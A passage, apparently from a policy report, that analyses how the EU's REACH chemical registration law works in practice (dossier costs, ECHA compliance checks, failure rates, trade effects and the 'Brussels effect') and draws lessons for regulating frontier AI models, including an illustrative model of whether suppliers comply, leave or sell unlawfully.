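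Competitors do not always agree on what is fair, and early guidance was only advisory. In January 2016, a binding Commission regulation on data sharing replaced most of a recommendation from the Directors' Contact Group (2014), which brought together officials and industry representatives.

Cefic's *What it takes to prepare and maintain a REACH registration dossier* puts the average cost of a dossier at between €50,000 and €2 million, including studies, ECHA's fee, staff and contractors. Entering the information into ECHA's software takes 100 to 150 hours on average, and can take more than 400 for a substance made in quantities above 1,000 tonnes. Cefic represents the companies that pay these costs, and the range is too wide to give much idea of the cost for any one chemical. But even €50,000 matters at small volumes. For the Rotterdam firm, it would come to €1,250 for each tonne imported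 in the first year, or €125 a tonne over a decade of importing 40 tonnes a year.

Most of the money spent on registration probably goes on producing data. Cefic's *Registering Low Molecular Weight Polymers* (2025) estimates the cost of extending registration to some of the polymers that REACH now exempts. The average dossier would cost about €1 million, with around 90 per cent going on data and the rest on preparing, managing and submitting the files. Cefic has an interest in a high total, but less obviously in the share that goes on data.

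### What had to exist before the law

When the EU adopted REACH in 2006, legislators could fill much of the annexes with tests that laboratories already knew how to run and other governments already accepted. According to APEC, the OECD had spent 50 years harmonising chemical safety methods by about 2020, so that work began more than three decades before REACH. AI has few agreed test standards of this kind, so legislators writing a similar list would have much less to copy.

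REACH also benefits from the stability of chemicals. About half of the experimental studies in ECHA's database date from before REACH, according to CIRS. A 1985 study of a solvent can still be useful if the solvent on sale today has the same composition and similar impurities. Some substances do break down quickly in water, and HSE advises companies to consider whether a test on aquatic life should use the original substance or what it turns into. An AI developer, however, can change how a model behaves by training it further or altering its safeguards, so last year's test results may apply to a system that nobody uses any more.

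Finally, another laboratory has to be able to repeat the test and get a similar result. Without this, ECHA would have little reason to trust a laboratory it had never seen, and a company that bought a letter of access would be paying for a result that might not hold for its own product. Guidelines help by setting validity criteria, which a study must meet before anyone can rely on it. In some dossiers HSE examined in 2025, the summaries of water flea and algae tests left out key validity criteria, so HSE could not confirm from them that the tests had worked.

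## How REACH dossiers are checked and how good the data are

ECHA can notice a missing validity criterion only if someone reads the study summary. Its staff do this in a compliance check, and by the end of 2025 they had checked less than a quarter of registration dossiers. Companies can sell their chemicals without a compliance check, because the right to sell depends on an earlier and much easier check.

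### From the completeness check to the national authority

Suppose the representative in Dublin registers the Indian solvent at 105.5 tonnes a year, relying on read-across from a similar chemical instead of a 90-day study of the solvent itself. ECHA first runs the completeness check, which does not cover the quality of the data. Software does much of the checking. According to ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the agency received 13,978 dossiers that year, including updates, and its staff examined 31 per cent of them by hand. It sent 639 requests for changes, then issued 13,600 positive decisions and 151 negative ones, the latter to companies that had not supplied complete data or had not paid the fee.

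The solvent now has a registration number and the first shipment can leave India. ECHA may never look at the argument about the similar chemical, because Article 41 of REACH allows it to examine any dossier for compliance but only requires it to examine a minimum share.

If ECHA picks this dossier, its scientists judge whether the content meets the requirements in the annexes. They have 12 months to draft a decision requiring any missing information. The representative then has 30 days to comment, and the member states' authorities have another 30 to propose changes. If they propose any, a committee of member states must agree on the text unanimously, and if it cannot, the Commission decides. The final decision sets a deadline for the new data. The representative can appeal, which suspends the decision until the appeal is resolved.

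After the deadline, ECHA examines what the company sent. If the company sent nothing, or nothing adequate, ECHA notifies the national authority, which for a representative in Dublin is Ireland's HSA.

If ECHA opened the check three years after registration, used its full 12 months and allowed two years for the study, the results would arrive more than six years after the first shipment, and the solvent would be on sale throughout.

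The limited checking of dossiers is the weakest point in "no data, no market", but there is a practical reason for it. ECHA concluded 190 full compliance checks in 2025, covering about 1,170 dossiers, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026). One check can cover several dossiers because companies that register the same substance rely on the same studies. At the 2025 pace, ECHA would need about twelve years to check the dossiers it receives in one year. If every company had to wait for ECHA to check its data before selling, trade in chemicals would largely stop.

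An AI regulator would have far fewer files to read, so it could judge the content of each safety report before the model went on sale, provided it employed people able to do so.

### From 5 per cent to 20 per cent

REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5 per cent of the dossiers in each tonnage band. Ylä-Mononen (2018), in *ECHA’s results on data quality in REACH*, a presentation by the agency's director of evaluation, gave the results for 2008 to 2017:

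| Tonnes a year | Dossiers | Checked | Share checked | Checks that led to a draft decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 18,408 | 1,350 | 7.3% | 934 (69%) |
| 100 to 1,000 | 11,342 | 430 | 3.8% | 332 (77%) |
| 10 to 100 | 5,714 | 71 | 1.2% | 45 (63%) |
| 1 to 10 | 6,929 | 101 | 1.5% | 31 (31%) |
| Total | 42,393 | 1,952 | 4.6% | 1,342 (69%) |

This count leaves out some special types of registration. After ten years, only the top tonnage band had passed 5 per cent, so a company importing 40 tonnes a year had little reason to expect a check.

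In June 2019, the Commission and ECHA launched a plan to check many more dossiers. The European Commission's *Chemicals* (2019) says ECHA would screen every dossier submitted before the 2018 registration deadline and start compliance checks for at least 30 per cent of substances. Screening is quicker than a compliance check. Software and staff search the whole database, along with outside data, for substances that deserve a closer look.

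Member states agreed unanimously that September to raise the legal minimum from 5 to 20 per cent, the European Commission's *Commission proposes to improve the compliance of chemical registration dossiers* (2019) reported. ECHA aimed to reach the new level by 2023 for substances above 100 tonnes and by 2027 for the rest. Its checks concentrate on eight properties that matter most for identifying dangerous substances:

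- genetic damage
- harm from repeated doses
- harm to unborn offspring
- harm to reproduction
- cancer
- long-term harm to aquatic life
- whether the substance breaks down in the environment
- whether it builds up in living things

The plan had a large effect. ECHA evaluated more than 10,000 dossiers between 2021 and 2025, according to *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations*, a summary by the consultancy CIRS Group of ECHA's June 2026 report. By the end of 2025, the agency had checked 16,100 dossiers since 2009, or 23.5 per cent of the total. Coverage was 34.5 per cent for substances above 100 tonnes. The share below 100 tonnes must be lower than the overall figure, and ECHA has until the end of 2027 to raise it to 20 per cent.

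Some of the increase may come from how ECHA counts dossiers. Its recent totals include every dossier that relies on the studies it examined, but the 2017 total may not. The number of substances is even harder to interpret. Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*, a law firm's summary, puts it at 3,200 by the end of 2024, while ChemRadar reports 2,380 a year later. A running total cannot fall, so the two figures presumably cover different groups of substances.

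ECHA also carried out fewer compliance checks in 2025, with 214 compared with 313 in 2024. Of the 2025 checks, 190 were full checks and 24 covered selected points. ECHA had planned 200 full checks, and it blamed the shortfall in its evaluation work on changes in its teams' capacity and on IT problems in the first half of the year.

### What the failure rates mean

Between 2008 and 2017, 69 per cent of ECHA's compliance checks led to a draft decision asking for more information. Yet the Commission said in 2019 that only about a third of dossiers fell short. Both figures are official and were published about a year apart.

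The Commission described its one-third figure in two ways. In June 2019 it wrote that a third of registration dossiers did not fully comply, citing its second review of REACH and other recent reports. In September it wrote that information was inadequate in about a third of the dossiers ECHA had checked. The June version is easier to reconcile with ECHA's results, because ECHA looks for dossiers that seem to have gaps rather than choosing them at random.

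Suppose 333 out of 1,000 dossiers are inadequate. ECHA screens them all and picks 300 for a compliance check, and because the screening works well, 207 of the 300 turn out to be inadequate. The failure rate is then 69 per cent among checked dossiers but 33 per cent among all dossiers. Better screening would raise the rate among checked dossiers even if the quality of the data stayed the same. ECHA's failure rate is therefore not a reliable estimate for the dossiers it has not checked.

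The 2025 figures include an extreme case of selection. ECHA examined 13 dossiers from companies that had left a joint registration to file their own data, and found almost all non-compliant. REACH requires ECHA to prioritise dossiers with separately filed data. These companies had also given up the shared studies, so the result is weak evidence about companies that kept them.

The failure rate also depends on how many properties are examined. If a dossier fails whenever any one of the eight key properties lacks adequate data, a third of dossiers can fail even when most of the data are sound. For example, if companies got each property right 95 per cent of the time and errors were independent, about 66 per cent of dossiers (0.95<sup>8</sup>) would be right on all eight. In reality, a careless company probably makes several mistakes in the same dossier, so fewer dossiers would fail at the same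 error rate.

Some failures are serious and others fairly minor. Ylä-Mononen listed the main reasons for non-compliance as waivers without proper justification, substitutes such as read-across that the company had justified or documented badly, and insufficient documentation in general. A dossier can therefore fail even if the substance is harmless and the company's argument is correct. But regulators cannot tell whether the argument is correct without the documentation. The presentation concluded that ECHA still lacked critical data from the more demanding studies, which it needed to decide whether a substance required further action.

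More recent numbers are no easier to turn into a failure rate. ECHA adopted 208 final decisions on compliance checks in 2025 and carried out 214 checks that year, but the ratio of 97 per cent is not a failure rate because a decision usually concludes a check that began in an earlier year. CIRS Group's summary of the five-year report gives 1,198 decisions between 2021 and 2025, but this can't be converted into a share of dossiers because one decision often covers many of them. In those decisions ECHA requested 6,693 pieces of information, between five and six per decision, which suggests that a dossier with one gap tends to have others.

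German authorities also reviewed the data, in a project called REACH Compliance, and ECHA took the results into account. In Britain, HSE completed checks on 13 dossiers in 2025 and drafted decisions on six. It chose only dossiers for substances new to the market since 2021, because most of the others contain little data. Britain gave companies that had been registered under the EU system extra time to submit their studies again, so its database is still largely empty five years after it left that system.

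### After ECHA asks for more

When ECHA does ask for data, it usually gets them. Between 2012 and 2017 it followed up 806 compliance checks, and in 692 of them (86 per cent) the company had met the requirements by the deadline. In the other 114, the company had sent nothing or had offered an unacceptable substitute, and ECHA asked the member states to consider enforcement. Thirty-eight of these cases were still open when Ylä-Mononen presented the figures.

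The rate now seems to be lower. ChemRadar reports that ECHA followed up 241 substances in 2025, that companies had supplied the requested information in about 70 per cent of cases, and that ECHA referred the remaining 30 per cent to member states. Bergeson & Campbell give the same figures for 2024, which may be a coincidence or an error by one of them. The comparison with the earlier period is rough because the old figures count dossiers and the new ones count substances. CIRS Group mentions a backlog of follow-up work.

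The data can change what regulators do. After receiving them, ECHA referred more than 15 per cent of cases to the member states with advice to consider further measures, such as tighter controls on how people use the substance. But in 2025 ECHA completed three assessments that had been waiting for results from compliance checks, and concluded in all three that no further action was needed for now.

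Even so, a company has little reason to submit good data before ECHA asks. If it skips the 90-day study, it saves the money unless ECHA notices, in which case it pays for the study several years late. Unless a national authority also fines it, the company pays no more than if it had complied from the start. Checking 20 per cent of dossiers instead of 5 per cent makes ECHA more likely to ask for the study, but doesn't increase what the company then has to pay.

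ECHA relies even more on trust when it comes to the laboratories. A compliance check examines the summary of a study, and the study may have been done in India under the supervision of Indian inspectors. If ECHA doubts that a laboratory followed Good Laboratory Practice, it can request an audit of the study. It requested 12 audits in 2025, 11 on studies picked at random and one because of a specific concern. Random audits are a good idea because a careful forgery would not raise suspicion, but 11 is very few when ECHA receives almost 14,000 dossiers a year.

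Member states can also evaluate chemicals that may be dangerous. In a substance evaluation, one country examines a chemical using any information available, and ECHA can then require tests beyond those the annexes require. Member states evaluated 221 substances in the first five years of this procedure, and ECHA requested more information on 159 of them. The process is slow, and countries now start few new cases, about seven a year between 2021 and 2025. However, 12 of the 14 evaluations concluded in 2025 ended with a recommendation to consider further measures.

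An AI law with a fixed list of tests would need something similar, since a regulator is likely to discover risks that nobody foresaw when the list was written.

### Foreign and European registrants

ECHA's annual statistics and the published summaries of its five-year report do not show whether dossiers from foreign manufacturers are worse than those from European ones. They break compliance checks down by tonnage or by substance, and give no separate rates for EU manufacturers, importers and "only representatives".

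This omission is surprising because most registrants now depend on a producer abroad. Importers and only representatives together accounted for 81 per cent from 2021 to 2025, according to CIRS Group. *ECHA*, a summary of the same report by the trade association European Outdoor Group, interprets the falling share of EU manufacturers as a sign that more substances are coming from outside the EU. EU manufacturers have kept a larger role in new chemicals, with 45 per cent of the registrations.

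It may be hard, however, to compare the quality of dossiers from importers and representatives with that of dossiers from EU manufacturers, because they can rely on the same studies. If the Dublin representative joins a group led by a German manufacturer, it relies on the German company's studies, so any gap in them affects both dossiers. Each company still files some information separately, such as the composition of its own product, and ECHA could compare those parts. The only large difference on record so far is in whether companies register at all, where inspectors found more breaches among importers and representatives than among EU manufacturers.

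### Out-of-date dossiers

A dossier that passed a compliance check in 2014 may be inadequate today. A company has to update its registration when its volumes, its uses or the evidence on hazards change. The Food Packaging Forum, a Swiss foundation, cites a 2019 finding that 55 per cent of companies had no system for updating registrations and 18 per cent were breaching the duty to update. It also says that companies that helped pay for the original joint dossier do not always contribute to updating it, since they already have their registration numbers and gain little from spending more.

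In 2019 the Commission was preparing rules on how quickly companies must update their dossiers. According to ECHA's announcement of its 2026 report, reproduced by Certifico (2026), late updates were still a problem, as were the availability and quality of the data. CIRS Group adds that toxicity data are severely lacking for nanoforms, versions of a substance made of extremely small particles, and that most companies registering them have not met their obligations.

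Campaigners and regulators draw different lessons from this record. In 2021 ChemSec, a Swedish environmental group, called the picture "dark" in its response to ECHA's previous five-year report, though it also saw hope. ECHA has tended to stress progress. Ylä-Mononen pointed to the high rate of compliance with ECHA's decisions, and ECHA's *Five years on* (2026) mentions both better dossiers and the number of substances still waiting for a full evaluation. The chemical industry also wants changes, mostly to simplify the law. Cefic published a ten-point plan for this in February 2025. According to pinfa, an association of flame-retardant producers, the plan also raised problems with enforcement.

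ECHA's argument is partly fair, since most companies that receive a decision do supply the data. But most dossiers have never been the subject of a decision, so the high response rate doesn't show that those dossiers are adequate. The campaigners have good reason to ask why people should be exposed to a chemical for years before its producer has to supply a missing study.

ECHA has begun to catch new problems earlier. In 2025 it screened 119 substances that companies had first registered above 100 tonnes the year before, either as new registrations or because volumes had grown. It found that 18 might need an EU-wide hazard classification or a restriction. Companies had been selling these substances at that volume for a year or two, rather than a decade.

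### Revoking a registration

Cancelling a company's registration would be the most direct penalty for bad data, because the company could no longer sell the substance. ECHA issued 206 decisions to invalidate or revoke registrations in 2025, compared with the 150 it had expected. The examples in its annual report concern companies that no longer exist, EU sanctions, and registrations that lapse under Article 50(3) of REACH. None involves a registration lost because of poor hazard data.

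Under Article 50(3), a company that receives a draft decision may stop making or importing the substance instead of supplying the data, and its registration then ceases to be valid. People in the EU benefit because they are no longer exposed to that company's product, but the regulator does not get the study, and people in other countries who use the same chemical learn nothing about it. A company can always avoid a rule that makes evidence a condition of sale by leaving the market.

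The Commission's 2020 Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability proposed requiring all dossiers to comply and, as a penalty for poor data, revoking the registration numbers of those that did not. This was to be part of a general revision of REACH, which the Commission postponed several times. It produced a first version in September 2025. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected that version on 26 September, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). Environment commissioner Jessika Roswall told ministers in October that there was no timeline for a new proposal, Agence Europe reported.

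On 27 April 2026, Roswall told the European Parliament's environment committee that the Commission would not go ahead with the REACH revision. The stated reason was that businesses and citizens needed certainty and predictability, according to CDX Regulatory News' *No REACH Revision for Now* (2026). The article also describes a shift of focus towards enforcement. Industry groups welcomed the decision and civil society groups opposed it, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*.

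The Commission can still change the annexes without a new law, through a committee of member states. One possible change is a "mixture assessment factor", a safety margin that accounts for people's exposure to many chemicals at once. REACH mainly covers one substance at a time, so even a fully compliant dossier on the solvent would contain little information about its effects in combination with others. In August 2026, the Commission's environment department highlighted research supporting such a factor, but Lorusso finds it unclear which changes will go forward.

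A separate law on ECHA, which would also amend REACH, is further along. The Commission proposed it in July 2025 to strengthen the agency's governance and stabilise its finances, since its income from fees is uncertain. According to a July 2026 note from the Council of the European Union, member states' representatives discussed the proposal that month and wrote to the Parliament's environment committee. With revocation for poor data off the agenda, the most useful thing the law could bring may be more staff to read dossiers.

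## What REACH did to trade and to chemical law elsewhere

Registration costs a company money whether or not ECHA ever reads the dossier. Much of that cost is fixed, since a 90-day study costs about the same for a company that sells 100 tonnes a year in the EU as for one that sells 900. Companies with small EU sales therefore have the most reason to leave the market.

Suppose registering the Indian solvent costs €69,000, and its maker earns €200 on each tonne and plans ten years ahead. Ignoring interest, the company must sell 34.5 tonnes a year to recover the money. A company selling 40 tonnes a year would stay in the market, while one selling 20 would leave. The remaining suppliers face less competition, so they can charge more and may sell more. A manufacturer can therefore gain from a costly rule if it complies and its rivals don't. If every supplier of a minor chemical leaves, the companies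 that use it have to find a replacement.

### What companies paid

In 2003, before the EU adopted REACH, the European Commission forecast that the law would cost between €2.8 billion over 11 years and €5.2 billion over 15. In an illustrative scenario, it put the health benefits at around €50 billion over 30 years. The Commission's second review of the law, *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018), had better figures for the costs but still no measured total for the benefits.

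Companies registered 2,998 older substances for the 2013 deadline, which covered those sold at 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year. This cost them an estimated €459 million, within the range the Commission had forecast. The average was about €153,000 per substance and €69,000 per registrant, the figure used for the solvent above. These averages are a poor guide because individual costs ranged from €543 to €666,000.

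Only €101 million of the total went on testing and information, whereas the chemical industry estimated that data would account for around 90 per cent of the cost of registering polymers. The apparent conflict arises at least partly because the Commission counted letters of access and membership of data-sharing groups under "registration", even though companies use both to pay for other companies' studies.

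Small firms had the most trouble. In its first review, in 2013, the European Commission concluded that it should reduce the burden on them, but it proposed no change to the main terms of the law. Instead it cut fees, by up to 95 per cent for the smallest companies. According to the Commission, the additional reductions came to €1.7 million in total between 2013 and 2016, while companies spent €459 million to meet a single deadline. The cuts could not help much because most of the expense was not fees.

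### Withdrawn substances and prices

Much of the evidence on how companies responded comes from a survey of chemical companies and their customers for the European Commission's *Monitoring Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), which concentrates on 2010 to 2013. Almost a third of companies said they had been affected by the withdrawal of a substance because of registration costs. About 16 per cent of downstream users reported that their suppliers had withdrawn something. The share was 32 per cent among formulators, which blend chemicals into mixtures, and 5 per cent among end users.

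The substances that disappeared for economic reasons were mainly specialty chemicals made in small amounts at low margins, as the break-even calculation would predict. Most affected customers looked for another supplier or substance, or changed the design of their product. The European Commission found no evidence of major harm across the EU from substances becoming unavailable.

About 20 per cent of companies raised their prices to recover the cost of REACH registration, while most absorbed it. Oil and gas prices had a larger influence on what customers paid.

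Companies that dislike a law have a reason to exaggerate its costs, so these answers may overstate them. A survey of firms still in the market will also miss some of those that left, and foreign manufacturers that stopped selling to Europe are especially easy to miss.

### What happened to imports

Economists often study a trade rule with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them. They then check whether trade fell below the prediction after the rule took effect. This method is hard to use on REACH because it applied to almost all chemicals from all countries, so there is no obvious comparison group of unaffected exporters. A fall in chemical imports after 2008 could also reflect the financial crisis.

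The 2018 review cites a 2016 modelling study of the effect of registration costs on trade, which found that REACH might have reduced the value of the EU's chemical exports by 0.01 per cent. The European Commission called this negligible and drew no firm conclusion, because the modellers had struggled to establish what would have happened without REACH. The estimate also covers only exports, so it does not show whether foreign manufacturers sold less to Europe.

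Registration data provide a rough check on that second question. Half of the registrations between 2013 and 2016 were for substances made outside the EU. Many foreign manufacturers evidently kept their access to the market, though the figure does not count those that gave up.

Studies of Chinese exporters give a better idea of which companies leave a market, although they examine other rules. Doan and Zhang (2022), in *Technical Barriers to Trade, Product Quality and Trade Margins*, linked company data to technical barriers, which include product standards and testing requirements as well as laws like REACH. According to an earlier version of the paper, the data cover all export transactions that Chinese customs recorded from 2000 to 2012, matched with a survey of industrial firms and a World Trade Organization (WTO) database of complaints about such barriers. Exporters that faced a barrier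 were more likely to leave the market. Those that stayed sold more and charged higher prices, and they improved their products by spending more on research and buying more foreign components and equipment.

This is the pattern a fixed cost should produce. However, the study covers only barriers that some government had complained about, which are probably more burdensome than average. The data also end in 2012, before two of REACH's three main registration deadlines.

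*How Exporting Firms Respond to Technical Barriers to Trade?* follows Chinese exporters of cigarette lighters from 2004 to 2008, as the EU began to require lighters that young children cannot operate. Exports to the EU fell in both value and volume, and the less productive companies left. The remaining firms improved their lighters in ways the rule did not require, but only in the year it took effect. The fall in exports lasted longer. The evidence that the rule caused these changes is stronger than a study of REACH could provide, because the rule covered one product from a known date. But lighter makers had to redesign their product, whereas a solvent maker under REACH only has to supply data about the product it already sells.

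American companies complained about the cost. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Trade Barriers That U.S. Small and Medium-sized Enterprises Perceive as Affecting Exports* (2014) reported that small chemical companies frequently named REACH as an obstacle to selling in the EU. Bill Allmond of SOCMA, an association of American chemical manufacturers, testified that REACH was the biggest trade obstacle for its smaller members, according to Chemistry World's *Europe says requirements for US companies are the same*. These were perceptions, and neither the commission's summary nor Allmond's testimony put a figure on lost sales.

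Poorer countries had reason to fear greater harm, since many of their exporters are small. Ackerman, Stanton and colleagues (2007) expected REACH to pose insignificant obstacles to almost all of the exports it covered from African, Caribbean and Pacific countries with historical ties to Europe, with problems only in limited, isolated cases. This was a forecast from the year the law took effect, so it doesn't show what happened later.

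The evidence suggests that REACH pushed out some small suppliers and minor substances without much reducing the overall chemicals trade, though nobody has shown this convincingly for imports. The result may also be a poor guide to AI, where a handful of frontier developers have enough revenue to spread the cost of testing across many customers. Smaller developers would be in a similar position to the supplier of 20 tonnes.

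### Complaints at the World Trade Organization

The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade forbids product rules that discriminate against foreign goods or restrict trade more than a legitimate aim requires. A government that thinks another country's rule does either can raise a "specific trade concern" in a committee of all the members. The concern has no legal force, but the other government has to answer it in front of its trading partners.

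Governments began raising concerns about REACH in the committee in 2003, when it was still a draft, and continued for more than a decade. It became one of the concerns raised most often in the committee's history. Objectors, including the United States, Japan, China and India, argued that the law was hard to understand and too costly, especially for small exporters, and that it put foreign companies at a disadvantage because they could not register directly.

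At the committee's June 2009 meeting, IISD reported, members debated 48 concerns, three of which related to EU chemicals policy. The United States questioned requirements under REACH itself. Japan questioned limits on organic tin compounds and new controls on dimethyl fumarate, a chemical that prevents mould. Japan's complaints were about restrictions on particular substances, so they would have remained even if registration had been free.

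The EU's main answer was that the same requirements apply to European companies. This is true of the data and the tonnage thresholds. It is less persuasive on access to information, where importers argued unsuccessfully in the S.P.C.M. case that they were at a disadvantage.

No government took REACH to formal dispute settlement during the years when these complaints were most frequent. This does not prove that REACH would have survived a dispute, because members resolve most specific trade concerns by talking. A case would have taken years and cost a great deal, and the complaining governments could hope to win clearer guidance or lower fees without one. Some of them were also writing similar laws.

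### Countries that adopted similar laws

South Korea passed a chemical registration law in 2013, known as K-REACH. Like REACH, it allows foreign manufacturers to appoint an only representative. In 2017 Turkey passed a law that is even closer to REACH. China has its own registration system for new chemicals, and the Commission says Korea and China have partly followed the EU's pattern.

These countries adopted similar laws for different reasons. Turkey is in a customs union with the EU and has applied to join it, so unlike Korea, it has committed to aligning its laws with the EU's. Britain inherited its version from its time as a member state. Counting all four as countries that the EU's example persuaded would therefore be an exaggeration.

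*Who Embraces Technical Barriers to Trade? (2020)* tested three explanations for why some countries harmonised their rules with REACH more than others. It sorted countries into levels of harmonisation and used ordered logistic regression, a method for ranked outcomes. Communication with other countries about the rules and competition for export markets both had strong support as explanations. Shared membership of intergovernmental institutions made no significant difference.

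The finding about exports fits the idea that access to a large market can spread a law. Another explanation is also plausible, because countries that sell many chemicals to Europe tend to have large chemical industries, and so have their own reasons to regulate them. How well a regression can control for this depends on its data.

The United States, which has one of the world's largest chemical industries and complained most about REACH, did not adopt a similar system. Congress revised the main federal chemicals law in 2016 and gave the Environmental Protection Agency stronger powers to order tests, but it did not require companies to file hazard data on every substance they sell. Officials still generally have to request the data.

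### Bradford's "Brussels effect" and Scott's account of US states

Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, gave the best-known explanation of how EU rules spread, first in a 2012 article and then in the book *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Bradford distinguishes two processes. In the first, companies that must follow an EU rule in Europe choose to follow it everywhere. In the second, other governments adopt the rule, often because companies that already comply want their domestic competitors to bear the same costs.

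Bradford sets five conditions for the first process:

- The market is large enough that companies are unwilling to leave it.
- The regulator has the expertise and authority to enforce its rules.
- The regulator chooses strict rules.
- Companies cannot escape the rules by moving, because the rules depend on where the customer is.
- Companies find it cheaper to keep one standard worldwide than to have a separate one for each market.

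REACH meets the first four fairly well, with reservations about enforcement, but has difficulty with the fifth. A carmaker may save money by building one engine for all markets. Registering a chemical, however, gives the EU information about the product without necessarily changing it, so a company can register its solvent in the EU and sell the identical solvent in Brazil with no dossier.

Evidence from companies supports this doubt. The European Commission reports that complying with REACH generally does not save them effort in other jurisdictions, because standards and testing requirements differ. Mutual acceptance of data does not help a company when another country requires a different test. Only 3 per cent of surveyed firms thought REACH had helped them open new markets outside the EU.

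Unlike a safer engine, a study can help countries where the manufacturer changes nothing. Once ECHA publishes the study's findings, a regulator in Brazil can use them. A confidential report on an AI model would not help other countries this way unless the EU regulator could share it.

Joanne Scott, another legal scholar, put more weight on this kind of borrowing. *From Brussels with Love* (2009), Scott's article on REACH and the United States, describes American states that turned to EU law because they found it useful. A state with few toxicologists can use data companies produced for Europe. An EU decision against a substance also makes it harder for industry to argue that the substance is indispensable. California's 2013 consumer product rules, for example, draw their list of chemicals for possible action partly from lists the EU had already compiled.

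In Scott's account, a state borrows from the EU only if somebody there wants stricter rules and federal law leaves room for them. This can explain why California borrowed from the EU while Congress did not, which market size alone cannot explain. The account's weakness is that states with strong environmental movements might have acted without the EU's example. The borrowing was also limited, since California used the EU's conclusions about dangerous substances but did not create a registration system that would produce new data.

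Bradford's argument has a similar problem with cause and effect. A law may resemble REACH because of pressure from exporters, a treaty commitment or a local scandal, and the resemblance alone doesn't show which. The theory is more convincing for the first process, changes by companies, because one can at least ask whether a company changed a product when no local law required it to.

### Whether companies changed their conduct worldwide

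Inside Europe, about 53 per cent of surveyed companies told the Commission's consultants that they had improved their safety measures because of REACH, most often with protective equipment and new instructions. About 39 per cent had received requests from customers to remove substances of very high concern, REACH's category for chemicals such as those that cause cancer. Companies need permission to use the worst of these after a set date.

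ECHA found a large effect from that permission system in Sweden. Five years after the EU added substances to the list, Swedish firms had cut their annual use of them by about 40 per cent. ECHA regards the finding as strong but warns that other countries may differ. Across the EU, the volume of such substances fell by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2021, according to the European Environment Agency's *Changes of market volumes of chemical subject to authorisation in 2010-2021*. After adjusting for the different start dates of the permission requirements, the fall was about 20 per cent. The agency says these figures do not show that regulation caused the fall.

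These results are about bans and permissions more than about data requirements. A company that will soon need permission to use a substance has a much stronger reason to replace it than a company asked for a missing study. The results also cover only Europe, so nobody can tell from the Swedish records whether the same companies' factories in Asia stopped using the substance too.

There is some reason to think many did not. The permission requirement covers the use of a substance within the EU, but not its presence in imported finished objects. Unless a separate restriction forbids it, a factory in Vietnam can therefore use a listed plasticiser in flooring and sell the flooring in Germany, while a German factory needs permission to do the same. About 4 per cent of suppliers of products containing such substances said they had moved away from production in the EU, and 9 per cent said they had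 stopped using the substance in their business.

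## How large a market must be to obtain the evidence

A company subject to an importer-side rule can comply, leave the market, delay its product or sell it illegally. It will produce the evidence only if complying is more profitable than each of the alternatives. REACH drove some minor chemicals off the EU market, and a smaller country that imposed the same costs could lose many more.

### A model of the supplier's choice

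A supplier that cares only about profit complies when P − C − D is greater than both L and U − F, where:

- P is its profit from the market, before any costs of the rule
- C is the cost of producing and filing the evidence
- D is the expected harm from disclosing it, for example if a secret formula leaks
- L is its profit from leaving or delaying, whichever is higher
- U is its profit from selling unlawfully
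- F is the expected penalty, meaning the chance of getting caught multiplied by what that would cost

The table applies this to the Indian solvent over ten years and to a frontier AI model over one year. The numbers are illustrative except for the €69,000 average, which comes from the 2013 REACH deadline.

| | Solvent | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the market (P) | €80,000 | €600 million |
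| Cost of the evidence (C) | €69,000 | €20 million |
| Harm from disclosure (D) | €3,000 | €80 million |
| Profit from complying (P − C − D) | €8,000 | €500 million |
| Profit from leaving or delaying (L) | €0 | €270 million |
| Profit from selling unlawfully (U) | €80,000 | €600 million |
| Expected penalty (F) | €10,000 | €480 million |
| Unlawful profit after penalties (U − F) | €70,000 | €120 million |

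The solvent maker sells 40 tonnes a year at a profit of €200 a tonne. Complying earns it only €8,000 more than leaving the market, and at 35 tonnes a year it would do better to leave. Selling without a registration is far more profitable, assuming a one-in-five chance of losing €50,000. At those odds, complying would be more profitable only if the loss exceeded €360,000, and REACH inspectors seldom fine anyone.

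Even so, more than four-fifths of the substances that needed a registration had a valid one in the 2024 inspections. Many companies obey the law without calculating the odds of being caught, and many customers won't buy an unregistered chemical. The model leaves out both, so it probably exaggerates how much chemical companies would cheat.

The AI developer's expected penalty is based on a 40 per cent chance of a €1.2 billion fine, which is 3 per cent of a €40 billion turnover. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to that percentage and restrict access to their models (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If the developer left the market, it could use the same servers for customers elsewhere and earn €250 million. If it waited six months, it would lose half the year's profit and still pay for the tests, but its secrets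 would be less valuable by then, which would reduce D to €10 million. It would then earn €270 million.

Complying is easily the developer's best choice here, and would remain so if the tests cost ten times as much. Secrecy matters more than the cost of testing. If disclosure at launch threatened to cost the developer more than €310 million, it would do better to delay. A regulator that stores documents securely and asks only for what it needs can therefore gain as much leverage as one with a larger market.

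### When the evidence already exists

In a country where the developer earned a tenth as much, P would be €60 million. If the developer had to produce the evidence for that country alone, C and D would stay the same, so it would lose €40 million by complying and would leave the market instead.

But if the developer had already produced the evidence for the EU, adapting and filing it might cost only €1 million. Disclosure would also do less additional harm, perhaps €10 million, because another regulator would already have the documents. Complying would then be worth €49 million, compared with €25 million from using the servers elsewhere. The country would not need large fines either, because an expected penalty above €11 million would make unlawful sales less attractive than complying.

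This works only if the supplier has the right to reuse the evidence. Chemical companies often rely on jointly owned studies, and permission to use a study in one jurisdiction may not cover another. The owners can then charge again for a study they finished years ago. Great Britain faced this problem after Brexit.

### Great Britain's missing data

About 20,000 substances on the British market had EU registrations before Brexit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive did not receive the data, so the government asked companies to register the substances again.

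*UK REACH Alternative Transitional Registration Model (ATRm)* (2024), an impact assessment by Britain's environment ministry, Defra, put the cost of registering 21,000 substances at £2.17 billion, an average of £103,000 each. Most of this would pay for access to studies that industry groups had already submitted to the EU. The ministry calculated that a registration would cost only 24 to 30 per cent as much without that expense.

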